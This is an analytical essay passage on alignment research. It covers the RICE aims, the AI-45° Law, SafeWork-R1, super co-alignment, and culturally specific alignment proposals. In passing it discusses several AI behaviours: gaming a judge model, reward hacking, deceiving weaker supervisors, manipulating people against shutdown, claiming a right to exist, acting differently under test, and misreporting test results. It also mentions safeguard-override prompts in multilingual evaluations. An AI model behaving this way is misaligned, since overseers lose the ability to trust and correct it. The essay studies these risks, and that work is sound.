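Ji also led *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field that many later papers cite. It sets out four aims, abbreviated as RICE. *Robustness* means that a system keeps working as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. *Interpretability* means that people can understand the system's reasoning, including what happens inside a neural network. *Controllability* means that people can oversee the system's decisions and intervene. *Ethicality* means that the system consistently upholds human norms and values.

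"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" also distinguishes "forward" alignment, training a system to behave well, from "backward" alignment, checking whether it does and governing it accordingly. Safe RLHF is forward alignment and mostly serves ethicality. Testing the finished model for deception would be backward alignment.

*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the four aims with an earlier scheme that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment. The difference affects what a claim of progress on alignment means. Making a car's vision system better at recognising a stop sign covered in stickers is progress on alignment under the Peking University definition, but it does not show whether the system pursues the right goals.

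*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) addresses the four aims but argues that interpretability is not enough. It proposes that a system should also have an internal model of cause and effect, so that it can explain why a particular action is likely to threaten a particular human value.

The four aims can also conflict. If a manager orders an AI agent to delete a factory's accident records, a fully controllable agent would obey, while a fully ethical one would refuse. A developer who wants both has to decide which comes first, because the list doesn't rank the aims.

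### The AI-45° Law

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai AI Laboratory propose that AI safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, AI would then follow a 45-degree line. The "law" is a recommendation, and they allow some deviation from the line. They believe that today's AI is far below it, and they call such powerful but fragile systems "crippled AI".

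The dangerous part of the graph is the lower right, where capability is high and safety low. Yang and colleagues place five "red lines" there, taken from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The early-warning "yellow lines" of the laboratory's later risk framework also appear here. A model would need only basic tests before reaching a yellow line and much stricter ones after crossing it.

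*R²AI* (2025) restates the rule more sharply. It describes short deviations as tolerable, but states that staying below the line raises the risk of catastrophe and that rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. The last claim is questionable, because a developer who can make a model safer without making it less capable has no reason to stop at the line.

To follow the line, Yang and colleagues recommend three layers of methods, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation":

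| Layer | Pearl's question | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | What is it? | Training on good examples; removing the effect of harmful data |
| Intervenable | What happens if we change something? | RLHF; study of a model's internal workings; training against attacks |
| Reflectable | What would have happened otherwise? | Models of the world; systems that examine their own values |

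The comparison with Pearl is fairly loose. On his ladder, data from a lower rung is generally insufficient to answer a question from a higher one, however much there is. It is much less clear that safety methods depend on one another in this way. For example, RLHF is on the second rung, but it doesn't require a model to understand cause and effect. The layers are more useful as a rough list of what is missing, since the methods in the third layer are the least developed.

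### SafeWork-R1

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to move a real model along the line. The laboratory started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles both text and images, and retrained it in four stages:

1. The model learned to reason at length from worked examples, many of which came from stronger models.
2. Reinforcement learning improved its general ability first, then its safety, values and general ability together. The laboratory chose this order because models tend to forget safety training if harder general training follows it.
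3. Further training rewarded shorter reasoning. Reasoning models often discuss harmful material in their working even when the final answer is safe, so less working means fewer chances to do so.
4. The model learned to search for information and to state how confident it was in an answer.

Three other models, called verifiers, scored its answers during training. The safety verifier learned from 45,000 examples combining text and images, as well as text-only data, to recognise unsafe answers and needless refusals. The value verifier learned from over 80,000 examples of moral and social conflicts. The knowledge verifier penalised lucky guesses, meaning correct answers that the model could not give consistently.

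The fourth stage uses the same kind of Lagrangian as Safe RLHF to balance accuracy against reliable confidence. The second stage, however, combines four kinds of reward with fixed weights. That approach did worse in the Peking University experiments, so adjustable weights might have worked better in this stage too.

These are the main results, in per cent:

| Test | What it checks | Original model | SafeWork-R1 |
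|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests that use images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Requests that are safe or unsafe depending on the image | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Text and image that are harmless alone but not together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest-Safe | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Chinese questions designed to provoke violations of human values | 39.1 | 65.3 |
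| Five general tests (average) | Science, mathematics and reasoning | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The gains are large, and the XSTest score shows that the model did not simply learn to refuse. But instruction following fell by 11 points (last row), which contradicts the laboratory's claim that it improved safety without reducing general ability. The laboratory describes this fall as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept. The loss is particularly bad in alignment work because following instructions is a large part of doing what users intend.

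Shanghai AI Lab also tested SafeWork-R1 against about 30 known ways of getting around safeguards, as well as automated attacks. The model gave harmless answers 95.4% of the time when the attacker sent one message and 90.2% of the time over longer conversations. The original model's rates were 79.4% and 60.6%, and those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 95.7% and 81.0%.

These figures are probably too high for SafeWork-R1, because the judge was the laboratory's own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards in training. A model can learn to exploit its judge's blind spots. When researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful answers that the verifier had not given high harm scores. The FLAMES and XSTest results are more convincing because other models judged them.

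The results on confidence are more solid because researchers could check the answers against known facts. Across four search tests, the share of confident wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. A doctor asking the model about drug interactions would still get many wrong answers, but far fewer of them would sound certain.

The laboratory says SafeWork-R1 has safety "aha moments", because at certain words, such as "avoid" and "remember", the model's internal state suddenly carries much more information about the safe answer. This correlation doesn't show that those moments cause the safe behaviour. The laboratory also says the model never deceives users. It bases this on software that analysed the language of conversations with 237 people, but such software can't detect a convincing lie.

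SafeWork-R1 shows that a laboratory can make a model's answers safer while improving most of its other skills. But it hardly tests the red lines for which the AI-45° Law was designed, because none of its evaluations checked whether the model would copy itself, seek power or hide its abilities from its developers.

### Can safety and capability share a graph?

A 45-degree line is meaningful only if both axes use comparable units. On a graph of height against weight, the angle of a growth curve depends on whether height is measured in centimetres or inches. The angle in the law also depends on the units chosen, and Yang and colleagues define no common unit when they introduce the law.

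In practice, the laboratory plots average benchmark scores. If we take its 2025 figures at face value, they give a surprising result:

| Model | General average | Safety average | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 68.7 | Above the line |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2 | 63.4 | Slightly above |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | Above the line |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | Above the line |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | Slightly above |
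| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | Slightly below |

By this measure, five of the six models were already safe enough for their capability, and SafeWork-R1 was so far above the line that it might be holding back innovation. Its safety rose by 25.8 points and its general ability by 7.7, so its path was at about 73 degrees rather than 45. Benchmark points are a poor unit for the law because harder safety questions would have put every model below the line without any change to the models.

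Expected harm, the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do, would be a better measure. Suppose an AI agent makes payments of $1,000 and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, for an expected loss of 10 cents per payment. If a more capable agent handles payments of $1 million, its error rate has to be a thousand times lower, or one in 10 million, to keep the expected loss the same.

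On a graph of this relationship, the horizontal axis shows how much damage a failure could do, and the vertical axis shows how many tasks the system completes per failure. If both axes are logarithmic, with each step a tenfold increase, the relationship is a 45-degree line. Its height depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. The law can therefore have a precise meaning, but it then concerns only the damage a system could do, which is one part of capability.

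Measuring it is much harder than counting failed payments, because nobody can run 10 million trials to see how often a model helps someone start an epidemic. Keeping expected harm constant may also be the wrong goal for disasters that people could never recover from, because no later successes could balance the loss. And running a million copies of a model instead of a thousand raises the total harm, even though no single copy has become less safe. For the most dangerous systems, the law is still mainly a reminder to invest more in safety.

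### Built-in safety in 2026

*SaFeR-ToolKit* (March 2026) has the largest measured improvement among newer work of this kind, though it is not clear that a Chinese laboratory led the project. Some of its data comes from BeaverTails-V, a dataset by Ji and colleagues. Before the model answers a question about an image, it goes through a fixed sequence of "virtual tools". It uses some to describe the image, others to work out what the user wants, and the last group to decide whether to answer, warn or refuse. Each step leaves a record that people can check.

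The training set has about 31,000 examples. On a scale of 0 to 100, the three-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 29.4 to 84.4 and its helpfulness score from 45.0 to 71.1. The seven-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 53.2 to 86.3 and its helpfulness score from 52.9 to 80.8. This is a strong result for such small models because improving safety and helpfulness together is harder than improving either alone.

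A score for the rigour of the model's reasoning rose even more, from 5.0 to 78.9 in the smaller model. The training taught the format of reasoning that the method relies on, which makes this gain less impressive. The record of that reasoning is useful for oversight only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. A model could write a sensible analysis of a photograph and decide on some other basis.

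Chinese researchers are also working on agents. Concordia AI's AI Safety in China newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts in October 2026 to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is closer to the failures that most worry alignment researchers, because an agent that games a test may have learned to pursue the score instead of the goal. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the same autumn, proposes a "safety-native" architecture and cites R²AI, so researchers are still developing the idea of building safety in from the start.

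### Super co-alignment

All these methods need a person or another model that can recognise a bad answer. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask what to do when AI is too intelligent for people to judge, and doubt that existing proposals will be enough. In one experiment, researchers used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. But a stronger model might learn to deceive a weaker supervisor, and a superintelligent one might have no reason to keep learning from it.

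The proposal combines outside oversight with motives inside the AI system. Automated oversight tools would detect where the AI's values differ from people's, identify the cause and correct it, while people kept the final decision. The safeguards would change as the AI developed. Existing methods it discusses include Aligner, in which a small model learns to correct a larger model's answers.

The inner part starts with a sense of self. The system would learn about its own body, abilities and experiences, and how its actions affect others. It would then develop theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and finally empathy, so that it treated another's suffering somewhat like its own. Zeng and colleagues compare this process to bringing up a child and want it to start now, while people can still control AI. They hope that a system with these abilities would avoid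 harm even in situations that no rule covers.

They see each part as protection against the weaknesses of the other. Theory of mind helps an AI understand people but also manipulate them, so oversight has to continue. An empathetic AI might also resolve a moral dilemma in a way people don't want, and then people would need to set the priorities. Rules alone may produce a system that obeys on the surface without understanding what the rules are for.

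Co-alignment means that people would change as well as AI. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI to revise human-centred values and to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They propose separate principles for people and for AI, and shared ones such as mutual trust and respect for different kinds of intelligence. The principles are meant for AGI and superintelligence, since current systems could not help design shared values.

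Very little of this has experimental support. The article is a position paper that reports no experiments of its own. It cites two earlier studies, by overlapping teams, in which agents with built-in empathy and theory of mind put others first when their interests conflicted. These studies are early evidence that designers can build such a motive into an agent. It is still a matter of argument whether the motive would survive as a system became far more capable or improved itself, and whether a machine needs a sense of self to think. Zeng and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees harmony between people and superintelligence.

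Empathy that starts from a machine's own experience may also be a poor guide to human needs. A care robot that can't feel cold might understand why a patient shouldn't fall but not why she needs a blanket. Its designers could teach it about cold, but then it would again rely on what people told it.

A deeper problem is distinguishing mutual adjustment from manipulation. If a very persuasive AI convinced people that switching it off was wrong, its values would match theirs, but people would have lost control. Leaving the final decision to humans is a safeguard only if the AI has not manipulated their judgement. Giving AI a right to exist would make it harder to keep control, because people might need to shut down an AI precisely when it objected. Zeng and colleagues would need to explain how to decide which changes in human values are acceptable, and who should decide.

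Researchers could already test part of the proposal by training two versions of a current language model, one with an empathy mechanism and one without. They could then give both a task in which deceiving a person would earn a higher score. If the version with the mechanism deceived people less often, even when it had no sign that anyone was checking, the case for built-in empathy would be much stronger.

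## Whose values should AI follow, and what do non-Western moral traditions propose?

Zeng and his colleagues want people and AI systems to develop shared values, but they leave open which people would take part. Critics of alignment research ask the same question about the chatbots people already use. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. Every alignment method builds somebody's values into a model.
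2. The people who rate answers and write the rules are mostly Western or English-speaking.
3. Models therefore carry Western values to users elsewhere.
4. This is unjust, unsafe or both.

Suppose a 26-year-old woman in Jaipur asks a chatbot, in Hindi, whether to refuse a man her parents want her to marry. She has met him twice and feels no connection. The chatbot could tell her that the decision is hers alone, suggest asking a sympathetic aunt to speak to her parents, or reassure her that affection often grows after a wedding. Each answer implies a view of what a daughter owes her parents.

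### Can a developer avoid choosing values?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides alignment into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow some set of values, and a normative part, which values those should be. He argues that developers can't skip the normative part by letting a system learn values from human behaviour, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

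Broad principles also require a choice about whose values to follow. Companies commonly aim to make their models helpful, harmless and honest, but Varshney (2023) asks in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?" An answer that helps the woman in Jaipur may hurt her parents, and whoever rates that answer has to decide how much the parents' feelings count, so the first premise is sound.

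### Who rates the answers, and who writes the rules?

The second premise is only partly right. Zhang and Lu write in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* that companies routinely outsource rating work to countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. They cite a 2023 Time investigation that found Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for reviewing disturbing content for OpenAI. Companies publish little about where their raters live, so it is hard to check other critics' assumption that most come from English-speaking countries.

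The raters' nationality may matter less than their instructions. Varshney argues that the firms supplying this labour make workers apply the AI company's values, and may withhold payment if they don't. A Kenyan rater who would personally tell the woman to listen to her parents might still have to prefer an answer that stresses her independence.

A few companies, most of them American, write the rules for the most widely used models, but those rules are not necessarily Western in content. Varshney objects that Anthropic's "constitution", its written principles for its Claude models, draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he considers an example of Western universalism. Yet delegates from China, Lebanon and India helped draft the declaration, and India voted for it in 1948, so it is hard to call it simply Western. Article 16, which requires the "free and full consent" of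 both spouses, bears directly on the woman's question. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because of that article, so the declaration was never everyone's view.

### Do models answer like Westerners?

Early studies found a clear Western tilt in the values language models express. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one that compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with nationally representative surveys. All five expressed values resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's values in 71–81% of cases, but didn't remove the tilt.

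If the developer's nationality were the main cause, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They used two sets of questions. The first was a 36-item questionnaire on moral intuitions, such as loyalty and purity. The second was 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They asked each model the questions 20 times in each condition and compared the answers with those of about 500 people per country for the first set and over 2,300 per country for the second.

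Both Chinese and American models answered World Values Survey questions more like American respondents than like Chinese ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed little.

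This result is surprising in a country that requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", though officials enforce that rule mainly on political content, not on attitudes to divorce. A likely explanation is that all these models learned from much of the same English-language text. If so, hiring different raters would only partly remove the tilt.

The result may not hold for every Chinese model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used a different method and found that Alibaba's Qwen matched Chinese values closely on every dimension it measured, while DeepSeek looked more like the American models.

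### Models know more about other cultures than their default answers suggest

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked newer models to estimate how a population would answer ten World Values Survey questions, rather than to give their own opinions. They tested one model each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8), OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Google (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3.6-Plus) on 40 countries, and placed the estimates and the real results on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life.

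The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. When the prompt named the country, the average distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. The models were most accurate for Iran and least accurate for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and South-East Asia.

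Some of the Western bias remained. Three of the four models overestimated how much people valued self-expression, and the Chinese model, Qwen, overestimated it most.

The models' portrayal of a country's values was also out of date, matching on average a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In six of the countries, including India and Indonesia, values had moved in one direction and then turned back, but the models reproduced these reversals in only 4 of 24 cases.

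Daryani and colleagues found that naming a country helped a lot, while Haslett and colleagues found that a national persona barely mattered. Both results can be true, because a model may be able to predict how most Indians would answer without using that information when asked for its own view. The newer models may also be better. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together near the middle of the scale, but Daryani and colleagues mostly did not see this in 2026.

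### What happens when people ask for advice?

The most relevant test for the woman in Jaipur would examine the advice AI models give rather than their survey answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including one about an arranged marriage much like hers. He varied the language and which of ten countries the user claimed to be from, and collected 840 answers. Two other AI models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

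He reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on average, with gaps of 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The gap for arranged marriage was among the largest of any topic, at about 1.8. Japan was the exception, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys suggest they are.

These gaps are less reliable than they look. They are based on only ten dilemmas, nobody from the countries concerned checked the scores, and attitudes to divorce were used as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage. The conversion of survey results to the five-point scale also looks wrong, since it makes Americans appear slightly more traditional about divorce than Indians.

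The scores for the advice itself don't depend on that conversion and are more reassuring. The judges' instructions defined 3 as balanced. Answers to Hindi prompts averaged 3.15, or 2.93 when the user also said they were from India, compared with 4.23 for the same dilemmas in English with no country named. The models therefore adapted their advice to Indian users, and on this measure that advice was neither strongly individualist nor strongly collectivist.

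### How far can anyone trust these measurements?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. A researcher could therefore make a model look more or less Western by reformatting the questions.

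Comparisons between models seem more reliable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), from Moscow, tested 20 models on scenarios in which both choices were legitimate. It varied the topic and the role the model played, and tested 11 of the models in Russian as well as English. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models mostly kept the same order. A claim that one model leans further towards self-expression than another is therefore safer than a claim that either is a certain distance from Indian values.

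The third premise is true of models' default answers, though the size of the tilt is uncertain and the newest models adapt fairly well when they know where a user lives.

### Safeguards are weaker in many languages

A model can also treat users unequally even when they agree about values. People in Nairobi and London both want a chatbot to refuse to help a murderer, so if its safeguards fail in only one of their languages, the problem is uneven quality.

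The joint language tests by AI safety institutes are the best evidence on this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

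On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. In most other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, the models did slightly worse than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The models were weakest against attempts to override their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these only about half the time. On privacy, however, one model did about 8% worse in English than in its best other language, and the other did 14% worse.

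The institutes ran most tests only once, with few annotators per language, and both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current frontier models. But a Singaporean exercise in 2025 found a similar pattern. Testers across nine Asia-Pacific countries got past safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

AI judges also make more mistakes in some languages. In the joint test, a third model's verdicts differed from human verdicts in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. It often approved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A company that relied on such a judge could overestimate how safe its product is for Telugu speakers.

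Even a test of safeguards depends on local law. One Cantonese prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that reviewed the answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there.

Kenya's role in the exercise is also relevant to who sets the rules. Singapore led the work and built the tools. Kenyan experts annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models or define the measures, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

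### When is a mismatch unjust or unsafe?

A gap between a model's answers and a national survey isn't automatically a fault. As Gabriel points out, we can't learn what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. If most people in a country thought a daughter must marry the man her father chose, a chatbot that agreed would score high on cultural alignment while giving her terrible advice.

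She is asking because she has doubts, so she may not share the majority's view. A model that infers from her use of Hindi that she values obedience treats her as if she held the average view in her country. Closer cultural alignment could therefore make a chatbot worse for people who disagree with those around them and may have nobody else to ask.

The argument that this is unjust is stronger when it is about power. A few companies decide how chatbots answer personal questions from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have no say in the rules and no practical way to appeal. This would be objectionable even if the companies chose good values, much as people object to a foreign government making their laws even when the laws are sensible.

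The safety argument is about local knowledge. "It's your life, just say no" could be dangerous advice for a woman who depends on her family for housing or who might face violence if she refused. A good answer would include questions about these risks and information on where she could get help in Rajasthan. A model can provide this without taking a position on individualism.

### Varshney's dharma-based architecture

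Kush Varshney's proposal is the most technically detailed of those based on non-Western moral traditions. Varshney, who describes himself as an American Hindu, wrote it at IBM's research centre in New York State. It counts as non-Western here because its argument rests on Hindu moral philosophy, although Varshney and IBM are American. IBM belongs to the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, so his case for open models suits his employer's position, a connection he discloses.

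He criticizes moral absolutism, the belief that one set of moral rules is correct for everyone. He thinks alignment methods assume it, because a company writes one set of instructions and applies it everywhere. As an alternative, he uses a distinction from Hindu thought. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is conduct that is good for everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living things. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular situation, given their skills, relationships and position.

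He sets four requirements for alignment:

- Developers can adjust a model to their users' values and to local regulations.
- Values depend on context and come from the communities that will use the system.
- People can express values in forms other than commandments, such as stories, painting or dance.
- The method is cheap enough for those communities to use.

He illustrates the last requirement with a story from the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient Indian epic. Ekalavya, a tribal youth, teaches himself archery after a royal instructor turns him away. The instructor then demands Ekalavya's right thumb as a fee, which leaves him unable to use what he has learned. Varshney argues that open access to a model is of little use if adapting it costs too much.

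To keep costs down, he chooses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A charity or university could afford to train such an "adapter" even if it could never train the whole model.

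The full system would start with an open model. Communities would turn their principles and stories into training data, use that data to make adapters, and keep the adapters in a public library where others could revise them. For each question, an orchestrator program would choose one or more adapters to fit the situation. It would use a method called a contextual bandit to learn from feedback which adapters worked well in which contexts.

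For the woman in Jaipur, the data might include the story of Savitri, also from the *Mahābhārata*. Savitri chooses her own husband and insists on him even after a sage warns that he will die within a year. An adapter trained on such stories might help the woman see that a daughter can respect her father and still refuse to change her mind.

The orchestrator is the weakest part of the design. It has to choose an adapter from her parents' religious community, one from an Indian women's organisation, or both, which is much the same moral question she asked. It also needs a signal of success, and if that signal is her approval, it may learn to favour answers she wants to hear. Varshney accepts that there are no ready-made tests for harms that depend on context, and leaves developing them to future work.

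He and his IBM colleagues described related technology in *Alignment Studio* (2024), but their example was a company chatbot that follows business conduct guidelines. This is a reasonable test of adapting a model to local rules, though business conduct is very different from family ethics.

### Ubuntu, Confucian roles and Buddhist care

Varshney notes that critics of colonialism in AI have often turned to relational ethics, which starts from relationships rather than separate individuals. Ubuntu, Confucianism and Buddhism all have versions of it. Writers in these traditions mostly discuss what AI should be like rather than how to train it, so the technical steps below are one reasonable way to apply their ideas.

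**Ubuntu** is a family of southern African ideas, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher based in South Africa, interprets it as a duty to honour relationships in which people identify with one another and act for one another's good. A chatbot guided by Ubuntu would treat the woman's bond with her parents as part of her well-being, and might ask whether there is a relative both sides trust. But it would not have to favour the marriage, because parents who forced her into it would hardly be acting for her good.

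**Confucian role ethics**, a term associated with the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, holds that people's duties come from their roles, such as parent, child, teacher or friend. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, advise children who disagree with their parents to object gently and remain respectful if the parents won't listen. The chatbot might therefore help the woman prepare what to say to her father. Its duties would also depend on its own role. A counselling service's chatbot should put her interests first, while a matchmaking website's should at least tell her that the company profits from weddings.

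**Buddhist care** centres on relieving suffering. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom has argued that people should judge AI by whether it helps to reduce suffering. Thomas Doctor and others, some of them at a Buddhist studies centre in Nepal, proposed in 2022 that intelligence grows with the range of beings a system cares about. A chatbot built on these ideas would ask what the woman and her parents fear before suggesting anything. Zeng's super co-alignment also relies on empathy, but as a motive inside the machine, whereas Buddhist care could be a standard for judging the machine's advice.

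| Tradition | Data | Training | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Parents, adult children and mediators discuss answers and rate them together | Reward answers that keep relationships open without forcing anyone to give in | Communities as well as individual users can challenge the advice |
| Confucian roles | Examples labelled with the chatbot's role and the user's | Use a separate reward for each role | Professional bodies check whether each role's duties are met |
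| Buddhist care | Reports on how users and their families fared weeks later | Reward lower distress for everyone affected, not immediate approval | Reviewers look for lasting harm and for dependence on the chatbot |

Each approach carries a risk in the woman's case. In a group discussion, a confident father may speak over his daughter. Role-based duties can protect hierarchy, since parents usually have more authority than children. And a system rewarded for reducing distress might persuade her to accept the marriage because that would end the quarrel fastest.

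Designers could respond by collecting the daughters' ratings privately, giving every role a right to refuse, and measuring distress over years instead of weeks. These safeguards are sensible, but the first two protect the individual more, which brings all these systems closer to the liberal values their supporters wanted to counterbalance.

### Relational pluriversal alignment

In a short 2026 paper, Zhang and Lu, who work at a Beijing secondary school and Zhejiang University, criticise both mainstream alignment and some of its critics. They agree with these critics that alignment reproduces colonial inequalities, but they object to treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as groups with fixed preferences. A well-paid software engineer and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may have very different relationships with AI.

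They propose three commitments. People most exposed to harm from AI should have more say over it. Developers should consider people's circumstances, such as their working conditions and dependence on a platform, instead of their nationality. And alignment should build on solidarity between people who face similar risks in different countries, rather than on adding up preferences.

For the marriage question, a developer might recruit women in Jaipur, Lagos and Birmingham who have faced family pressure to marry, and have them help write the training examples. The women could also have the power to make the company change advice that had put someone in danger. This is clearly better than looking for "the Indian view" in a national average, because these women know what can go wrong.

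But Zhang and Lu don't explain what to do when affected people disagree. Some women in such a group would probably be glad they had listened to their parents, and a developer would still have to decide how the model should answer. Without a way to combine preferences, the decision may fall to whoever runs the meeting. Zhang and Lu describe their idea as more a critical lens than a design blueprint, and it is more convincing as a critical lens.

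### Traditions disagree with themselves

The common objection to culturally specific alignment is that no culture has a single set of values. Hindu texts include Savitri's story but also the *Manusmṛti*, a legal treatise that critics cite as patriarchal. Dalits, whom the caste system has oppressed for centuries, have good reason to reject an adapter based on what upper-caste Hindus consider traditional. Confucian thinkers also disagree with one another. Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father, which is firmer than the advice in the *Analects*.

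The survey data also suggest that "Chinese values" would be a vague target for training. Haslett and colleagues found that, on the questionnaire about moral intuitions, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This doesn't explain away the models' American tilt, because their answers were even more American than the Chinese average.

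Varshney replies that disagreement is a strength of his approach. He compares Hindu thought to open-source software, which people can copy, change and contradict. He argues that defenders of Hindu thought can separate it from caste, but admits that critics could call his picture of Hinduism idyllic. His reply works for the public library, which can hold many rival adapters, but not for a single answer, where the system has to choose.

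Letting the user choose would help. The woman could ask for a traditional perspective, a feminist one or both, and see which sources shaped each answer. This would be easier to defend than an orchestrator that guesses which she wants from her language and location. But she might not know what to ask for, and her parents could choose for her if they controlled the phone.

### Who speaks for a culture?

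A government can demand obedience in the name of cultural values. China's rules require chatbots to uphold an official ideology, and the bill behind Russia's AI law cited "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In either country, an official could present criticism of a chatbot's censorship as foreign interference in local culture.

Varshney raises a similar problem in India. He writes that Hindu nationalists have appropriated arguments against colonialism to justify vigilantism and laws against Muslims. He calls his proposal the opposite of theirs because it is open to many philosophies. But his architecture has no rule about who may speak for a community, so a ruling party could publish an official adapter and require companies to use it.

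Supporters can fairly reply that the present system has the same defect, since American companies also decide on behalf of others and a user in Jaipur can't vote them out. Open models at least make it harder for any single authority to control every version, because people can keep running a copy their government dislikes. This protection is limited where a government can punish people for running such a copy.

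One practical test of a claim to represent a culture is whether people inside it can disagree without penalty. If women's groups, religious minorities and young people can publish their own adapters and challenge the official one, the claim is at least open to correction. Otherwise, "local values" probably means the values of those in power.

### Does choosing values make a system follow them?

Many technical researchers object that these proposals answer the wrong question. They argue that it hardly matters whether a model's instructions come from California or the *Mahābhārata* if its developer can't reliably stop it from deceiving people. A chatbot could learn to give respectful advice about parents whenever it detected a test, and behave differently the rest of the time.

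The objection is right that choosing values doesn't solve this problem. None of the proposals includes a way to detect deception or keep a highly capable agent under control. Varshney considers the risk of human extinction from AI remote and some arguments for tighter controls paternalistic.

But the technical problem and the choice of values are not completely separate. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the first and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, which fits moral theories about producing the best results more easily than theories about rights that nobody may violate. A duty to a parent, or a woman's right to refuse a marriage, may be hard to express as points to trade against other points. Someone who wants a system to respect such duties and rights therefore has a reason to care from the start about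 how it is trained.

Some moral choices also make a system harder to control. Varshney explains *viśeṣa-dharma* with the example of a doctor who may lie to protect a patient from shock. Many people would accept this from a doctor they trust. But a model trained to make such exceptions might tell the woman in Jaipur a comforting lie about her options, or tell its developers that a test had gone well when it hadn't.

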